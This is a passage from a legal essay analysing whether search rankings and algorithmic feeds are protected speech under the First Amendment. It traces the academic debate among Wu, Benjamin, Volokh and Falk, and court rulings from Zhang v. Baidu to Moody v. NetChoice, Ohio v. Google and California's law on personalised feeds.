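Google and Bing had begun to publish more of their own content in their results, and Wu concedes that this will sometimes be protected speech. He also acknowledges that Google curates some of its specialised searches more carefully than its general one. Finally, he accepts that a censorial motive is a "trump card". If Congress ordered Google to demote sites critical of the Senate, courts would immediately apply the First Amendment, even if search results were not otherwise speech. They would do the same if a state ordered search engines to block pages it considered treasonous, though Wu thinks the rights at stake would then belong mainly to the websites and the users.

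The last concession is a fairly good answer to Volokh and Falk's warning that a government power to regulate search results for barbers would extend to results about Mitt Romney. A rule against self-preferencing protects competition, unlike an order to demote one candidate's supporters. But judges would have the difficult job of detecting a political motive behind a law that mentions only fairness.

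Wu's article does not mention Yelp's complaint, and his first concession makes it difficult to say how he would decide it. The link to Yelp is an entry in an index, so under his theory a regulator could require Google to rank it by the same criteria as other pages. Google's own local listing, with its reviews and ratings, is closer to published content. A regulator that ordered Google to move that listing down the page would be telling a company where to put its own speech, which is close to what Florida did to the *Miami Herald*. Wu could reply that the order of results is still part of the tool, whatever the items are. His theory would help Yelp more if Google had pushed Yelp's page down than if Google had only placed its own listing above it.

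### Benjamin's rival test

Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, reached the opposite conclusion in the same issue of the law review. Benjamin (2013), in *Algorithms and Speech*, based his argument on what the Supreme Court's free speech cases have in common rather than on a comparison with newspapers. In those cases, he found, a speaker chooses to send a substantive message that a listener can recognise. Search results meet that standard because the company tells users which pages it considers most useful. Benjamin argued that courts could not exclude them without drawing an arbitrary line or greatly revising existing law, and that the use of algorithms was too small a departure to justify such a revision.

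Wu answers that the Court says this but courts don't follow it in practice. He points out that vandalism and political assassination also send messages. He adds that if Google conveys ideas such as "quality" and "usefulness", the designers of his coffeemaker did too.

The coffeemaker is a weak comparison because it gives its owner no information about other coffeemakers, whereas a ranking compares one page with another. The car alarm is a better comparison, and under Benjamin's approach the First Amendment might have to cover it. A town could still limit the noise, since a rule about volume doesn't depend on the message and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Wu's deeper concern is that judges would then have to review large areas of ordinary economic regulation, as they did in the early twentieth century when they struck down labour laws in the name of freedom of contract. The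 two professors disagree largely about how harmful it is to apply the First Amendment at the first stage and rely on the second to limit its effect.

Benjamin also left regulators more room than Volokh and Falk did. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for Jotwell in 2014, notes that he would let most antitrust laws apply to algorithmic speakers as they do to newspapers, though the government could not ban or compel a substantive communication. He also suggested that courts might withhold coverage from editorial decisions that are neither obvious nor communicated to the reader. This matters for Yelp because if users believed that Google ranked local businesses purely by relevance, and Google quietly put its own service first, the preference might send them no message. Kaminski infers that some companies would have to make it known that they are editors.

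She also criticises the history, pointing out that the Court has found whole kinds of messages outside the First Amendment, as it did with films in 1915 before reversing itself in 1952. And she doubts that the speaker's intention should matter so much. If a program with no human author wrote novels like Tolstoy's, readers would lose as much from a ban on them as from a ban on Tolstoy.

### Serving the user and persuading him

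Finally, Wu distinguishes tools from speech by their purpose. A tool "directly serves the user", while speech tries to persuade him. When someone searches for "who was Walter Pater", the Victorian critic, he argues, Google is only guessing what the user wants to find and has no doctrine about Pater to promote.

That seems right for Pater, but it works less well for a search such as "is global warming happening". Some users would be happiest with pages that confirm what they already think. If engineers put pages from scientific bodies first instead, they are serving the user by trying to inform his beliefs, so the same act has both purposes. Newspapers present the opposite problem, because their weather forecasts and television listings serve readers without persuading them of anything, yet nobody thinks the government may therefore edit them.

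Wu offers a finer test for programs that recommend books or restaurants. He considers a program more of a tool the more it merely tells the user about himself, and he thinks the First Amendment is more likely to cover the result as the programmer adds more of his own opinion. He imagines a restaurant guide whose programmer prefers French cuisine to everything else, and thinks a court would probably find it covered. By this standard a results page is a mixture. Adjusting results to a person's location and past searches tells him about himself, but counting links as a sign of importance applies a theory about the web that didn't come from him. Google also acted on a view about what makes a good page when it removed most price-comparison sites from the first page of shopping results, even if it tested that view on users.

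Professional advice raises the same difficulty. Wu notes that a doctor who gives a patient a grossly wrong diagnosis may be liable for malpractice, while one who makes the same mistake in a book usually is not. In 1985 Justice Byron White attributed the difference to the personal relationship between professional and client. Like a doctor, a search engine answers one person's question using what it has recorded about that person. But it is more like the book in that nobody at Google has considered the person's circumstances, and the same program answers everyone who asks.

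Wu's test could also give Google a stronger free speech defence for self-preferencing when its motive is worse. If Google puts its own reviews first because users like them, the placement serves users and falls on the tool side of the test. If Google does it to win customers from Yelp, it is trying to influence them, much as an advertiser would, and the Supreme Court has given advertising limited First Amendment protection since 1976. Wu does not consider this possibility. A court that treated the placement as advertising could still allow a good deal of regulation.

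## What courts have decided since 2014

### Zhang v. Baidu

A federal trial court in New York was the first to rule after the 2012 debate. New York residents who wrote about democracy in China sued Baidu, China's largest search engine, for leaving their articles and videos out of its search results in the United States, although Google and Bing listed them. They sued mainly under civil rights laws, alleging that Baidu was following the Chinese government's wishes, and asked for $16 million. On 27 March 2014 Judge Furman (2014) dismissed the suit under the First Amendment in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc*.

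Furman found it curious that Baidu's lawyers had cited neither the academic debate nor *Search King* and *Langdon*. He listed Wu's "Machine Speech" once, among other articles on the subject, and did not discuss its argument. He relied much more on Volokh and Falk's white paper, citing it twelve times by the count of Mayer Brown, Falk's law firm. He took from it the comparison with wire stories, guidebooks and the Drudge Report, the point that engineers build their judgments into the algorithms, and the answer to *Turner* that users can reach other search engines with a click.

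He did not adopt their whole conclusion, though. He wrote that there was "a strong argument" that the First Amendment shields search results from most regulation, but said he did not need to decide whether it does. Baidu won because the plaintiffs themselves alleged that it had deliberately designed its algorithms to exclude one side of a political question. That result might be consistent even with Wu's op-ed, which made an exception for specific human choices. We therefore learn little from *Zhang* about the ordinary automated rankings on which Wu and Volokh disagreed most.

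The ruling also helps Google less against Yelp's complaint than it first appears. In a footnote, Furman left open whether antitrust law can apply to search engines. He thought the decisive difference from *Turner* was that the plaintiffs wanted to penalise Baidu for the views it favoured, whereas a rule against self-preferencing could apply whatever the competing pages said. He also said that the weaker protection for commercial speech might extend to results that a search company deliberately shows to advance its own commercial interests, which is close to what Yelp accused Google of doing. Both this remark and the "strong argument" passage that helps Google are dicta.

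### e-ventures v. Google

E-ventures Worldwide, a Florida company that helps websites rank higher in search results, sued Google in a federal court in Florida after Google removed more than 200 of its sites from the results as spam. In 2016 the judge let the case go forward. He accepted that search results are generally protected. But e-ventures had alleged that Google misdescribed its removal policies and acted to suppress a competitor, and he would not reject those claims before seeing evidence.

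In 2017 another judge of the same court ruled for Google without a trial. He compared the removals to a newspaper editor's decisions about what to print, and held that the First Amendment protects the removals even if they are unfair or motivated by profit. The ruling goes further than *Zhang* because the dispute was commercial and involved no political viewpoint. If other judges followed it, Google's reasons for demoting Yelp would not matter. But it is one trial court's decision, and like *Search King* it concerned a deliberate choice to act against particular sites.

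### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court has never ruled on search results. It came closest in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws as a whole. To win such a challenge on free speech grounds, it had to show that each law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. On 1 July 2024 the justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover.

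Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to a platform's main feed, such as Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. When platforms use their own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, she wrote, "they are making expressive choices". She relied on *Tornillo* and *Hurley*, and added that a compiler who includes most items and excludes only a few is still protected. Volokh and Falk had made the same argument about search results in 2012.

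Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, called this part of the opinion dicta. That was a reasonable description, since the Court struck down neither law. But Kagan wrote it to guide the lower courts, and few trial judges would feel free to ignore it.

She also limited it to feeds that enforced the platforms' written rules against hate speech and other material. In a footnote she set aside "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", with no regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of only five justices who joined the whole majority opinion, wrote separately about the same problem, asking what should happen if an algorithm shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". She also had doubts about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what is hateful, and about moderation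 at the direction of foreign executives. Her doubt about foreign direction is hard to reconcile with *Zhang*, where Furman thought that the Chinese government's alleged influence made no difference to Baidu's rights.

Kagan and Barrett left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that only predict what a user wants to see. Such feeds look much like Wu's tools, because they serve the user without trying to persuade him of anything, just as Google, on Wu's account, has no doctrine about Walter Pater. But Wu's distinction depends on what the program is for, while Kagan's depends on whether the company applies its own standards to the content. If Google put reliable medical pages first because its users want reliable answers, Wu could call that a tool, but it would not be the kind of feed Kagan's footnote describes, because Google would be judging the pages by its own standard.

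Most of Google's ranking seems to be protected under the distinction Justice Kagan drew in Moody v. NetChoice, because link counts and spam rules apply to a page no matter who is searching. The parts that depend on a person's past searches are closer to what the Court left undecided. The Court has therefore left open a smaller share of search than Wu wanted to exclude from protection, unless it later decides that usefulness is not a "content standard".

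### California's law on personalised feeds

A California case now on appeal may show how much the footnote matters. A 2024 state law forbids platforms to give minors feeds based on the minors' information unless a parent consents. NetChoice failed to block that part of the law as a whole. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, said that judges would have to examine each company's feed, because some feeds express the platform's own message while others reflect users' preferences back to them. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately. On 5 August 2026 Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to suspend the law for any of them.

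Davila divided the making of a feed into two stages. The platform first removes material that breaks its published rules, which he accepted is expressive and the law does not regulate. It then ranks what remains by predicting how the particular user will react. Meta's system, for example, estimates the probability that the user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines these estimates into one score. Davila called the result "merely a mirror" of the user's interests, reasoning that a company can show someone cat videos without having decided that cats are good.

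The platforms answered that their employees design these systems and choose the goals. Volokh had earlier made the same point about the people behind the program, but Davila did not think it was enough. In his view, a company that decides to show users whatever they will find interesting leaves the choice of content to the algorithm, and editorial judgment lies in that choice. Boyden had made a similar objection in 2012, using the example of a search for rhododendrons.

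This reasoning could weaken search engines' claim to First Amendment protection. Each platform described its message as, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting", and Judge Davila held that this was not expressive. Volokh, Falk and Benjamin attribute nearly the same message to a page of search results. Google could reply that its ranking also evaluates the pages themselves. Davila did not need to address this, because the law exempts feeds based on search terms that are unrelated to the user.

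The judge's distinction is weaker than he suggests. YouTube's vice president of engineering testified that its system aims at long-term satisfaction, and choosing that over maximizing clicks involves a view about what is worth watching. The judge also took his description of the feeds as "dumb pipes" from Alito's opinion in *Moody*, which only three justices supported. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, called the order a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights. The order is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. The judge declined to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California was still filing its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October, MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported.

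### Ohio v. Google

Ohio brought the case most like Yelp's complaint. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court in Delaware County to declare Google a common carrier, a business legally required to serve all customers without unfair discrimination. He alleged that Google put its own products ahead of competitors' in search results, and he cited a study in which about 65 per cent of searches ended without a click to another company's site, according to MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*. Google replied that the study's method was faulty, partly because people often just want a weather forecast or a currency conversion.

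In his suit, Yost tried to have Google treated as a conduit. If a search engine carries information as a telephone company carries calls, a duty of equal treatment is a traditional regulation and the newspaper cases have little bearing on it. In 2022 Judge James Schuck let this theory go forward. He dismissed Yost's other claim, that Google was a public utility, according to Jones Day (2025), the law firm that defended the company. Google's First Amendment argument did not persuade him at that stage, as Eric Goldman recalled in *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)* on his blog.

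After three more years of litigation, Schuck gave judgment for Google on 15 August 2025. Under Ohio law a common carrier transports people or property for hire and offers to serve everyone alike, and he found that Google does neither. The user's internet provider carries the query to Google and carries back the new page that Google compiles in response. Ohio pointed out that Google answers anyone who types in a query, but Schuck thought it more important that Google openly chooses among the pages it might show. He did not rule on the First Amendment question.

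Three judges of Ohio's Fifth District Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the judgment on 8 June 2026. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the group blog that Volokh founded, includes long excerpts from the opinion. Judge Andrew King wrote that even if Google had a duty to carry a user's query fairly, the state was complaining about the "return leg", and what Google sends back is "Google's own expressive product", whereas carriers do not create their own cargo. He added that the law of common carriers grew up largely to control prices. Google charges its users nothing, so a duty of equal treatment would have to control the content and order of the results instead. He thought that Google's monopoly power might justify legislation but did not allow judges to invent a new kind of carrier.

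The finding that a results page is Google's own product is part of the holding, because it is why Google failed the first half of the test. The word "expressive" is not strictly necessary to that holding. A baker who delivers his own bread isn't a common carrier either, even though bread isn't speech. Schuck had reached the same result by saying only that Google "creates its own product".

In a separate discussion of the First Amendment, King called the suit "an attempt to regulate speech" and wrote that common carrier duties would trigger constitutional scrutiny. He also listed free speech among his reasons for not expanding the Ohio test, so the passage gives the result some support. But it is best read as dictum, because he had already found that Google met neither half of that test, and he did not hold that the Constitution forbids such duties or apply any level of scrutiny to them. He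 also suggested that Google's influence might support "narrowly tailored legislation" to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms, which leaves some room for a statute against self-preferencing.

The decision weakens the conduit half of Wu's functionality doctrine more than the tool half. Once a court has found that Google makes what it delivers, Google is hard to call a conduit. But a tool, such as a car alarm, can also be its maker's own product. King's use of the word "expressive" contradicts Wu on whether Google's results are a tool, but King offers no argument about tools.

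Four months earlier, Urbanski (2026), a federal judge in Virginia, had rejected the common carrier theory in *Richards v. Google LLC*. Thomas Richards, who ran a religious website critical of the Catholic Church, accused Google of hiding the site in partnership with the Vatican and asked for at least $544 million. Urbanski dismissed the suit, borrowing from Schuck the point that Google creates its own product. In a footnote he quoted *Moody* on expressive choices but said he did not need to decide whether the First Amendment barred the claims, since they failed on other grounds. King cited both this ruling and *Zhang*. Volokh pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy that *Zhang* had cited his white paper.

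Yost has since left office. In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, on his blog, Eric Goldman guessed that Ohio would not think the case worth pursuing without Yost. There seem to be no reports of a further appeal.

### The federal search monopoly case

Free speech arguments had little to do with the most important ruling against Google. In August 2024, in a suit by the Justice Department and a group of states, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. When Richards tried to rely on the decision, Urbanski observed that it concerned distribution agreements, not the order of results. Volokh and Falk had conceded that antitrust law may govern a speaker's business arrangements, so even on their theory Google had no obvious constitutional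 defence.

Some of the states had also complained that Google's results pages disadvantaged specialised sites such as Yelp. Mehta rejected that claim in 2023, before the trial, because the states had not shown that the practice harmed competition in the markets at issue. This was the part of the case that might have raised the speech question, but it ended on antitrust grounds, as the FTC's investigation had ten years earlier.

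Mehta's findings do weaken the claim that competition is a click away. He found that about half of American search queries went through the default placements the contracts covered, and that most users stay with the default. Volokh and Falk's expectation that dissatisfied users would leave now looks optimistic, although their reading of *Turner*, which depends on physical control, still stands. A court more concerned with practical control over an audience could use these findings to justify intermediate scrutiny, but it would have to explain why a monopoly newspaper deserves more protection than Google.

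### Answers written by AI

Google now places AI-written summaries above many of its links, which is one reason Goldman thought the Ohio opinion felt dated. At oral argument in April 2026, King asked whether a win for Ohio could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). A written answer looks more like Google's own speech than a list of links does, but no employee has chosen its words. This problem first reached a court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, according to AEI's critical commentary *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). She let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according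 to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case then settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many chatbot answers are protected, but no later American ruling appears to have decided the question.

### Wu and Volokh after Moody

Wu attacked *Moody* the day after the decision in another *New York Times* op-ed, "The First Amendment Is Out of Control". He objected that the justices had treated a company's curation as speech even when an algorithm does it, and he feared that the amendment was now stopping the government from doing some of its basic work, such as protecting people's privacy and safety. He had expressed the same worry about regulation in 2012. The California order suggests that, because of Kagan's footnote, *Moody* limits such laws less than he feared, at least until the Ninth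 Circuit rules.

Volokh mostly approved of the decision. In a January 2025 essay for the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power*, he argued that readers need private editors because the government isn't allowed to do the job. It can do little about misinformation, for example, so people count on publishers to screen it out. He thought platforms should have the same power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages. But he was more cautious than in the white paper, and said lawmakers should perhaps have more latitude to pass narrow laws that stop powerful technology companies from swaying an election.

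Volokh also concluded that at least five justices may accept some limits on the right to curate. Barrett had raised her doubts, Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch were more broadly open to restrictions, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson had urged the Court not to decide more than necessary. The limits Barrett mentioned concern automated predictions, AI moderation and foreign control. None of them would obviously help Yelp, which complained of deliberate choices by people at an American company.
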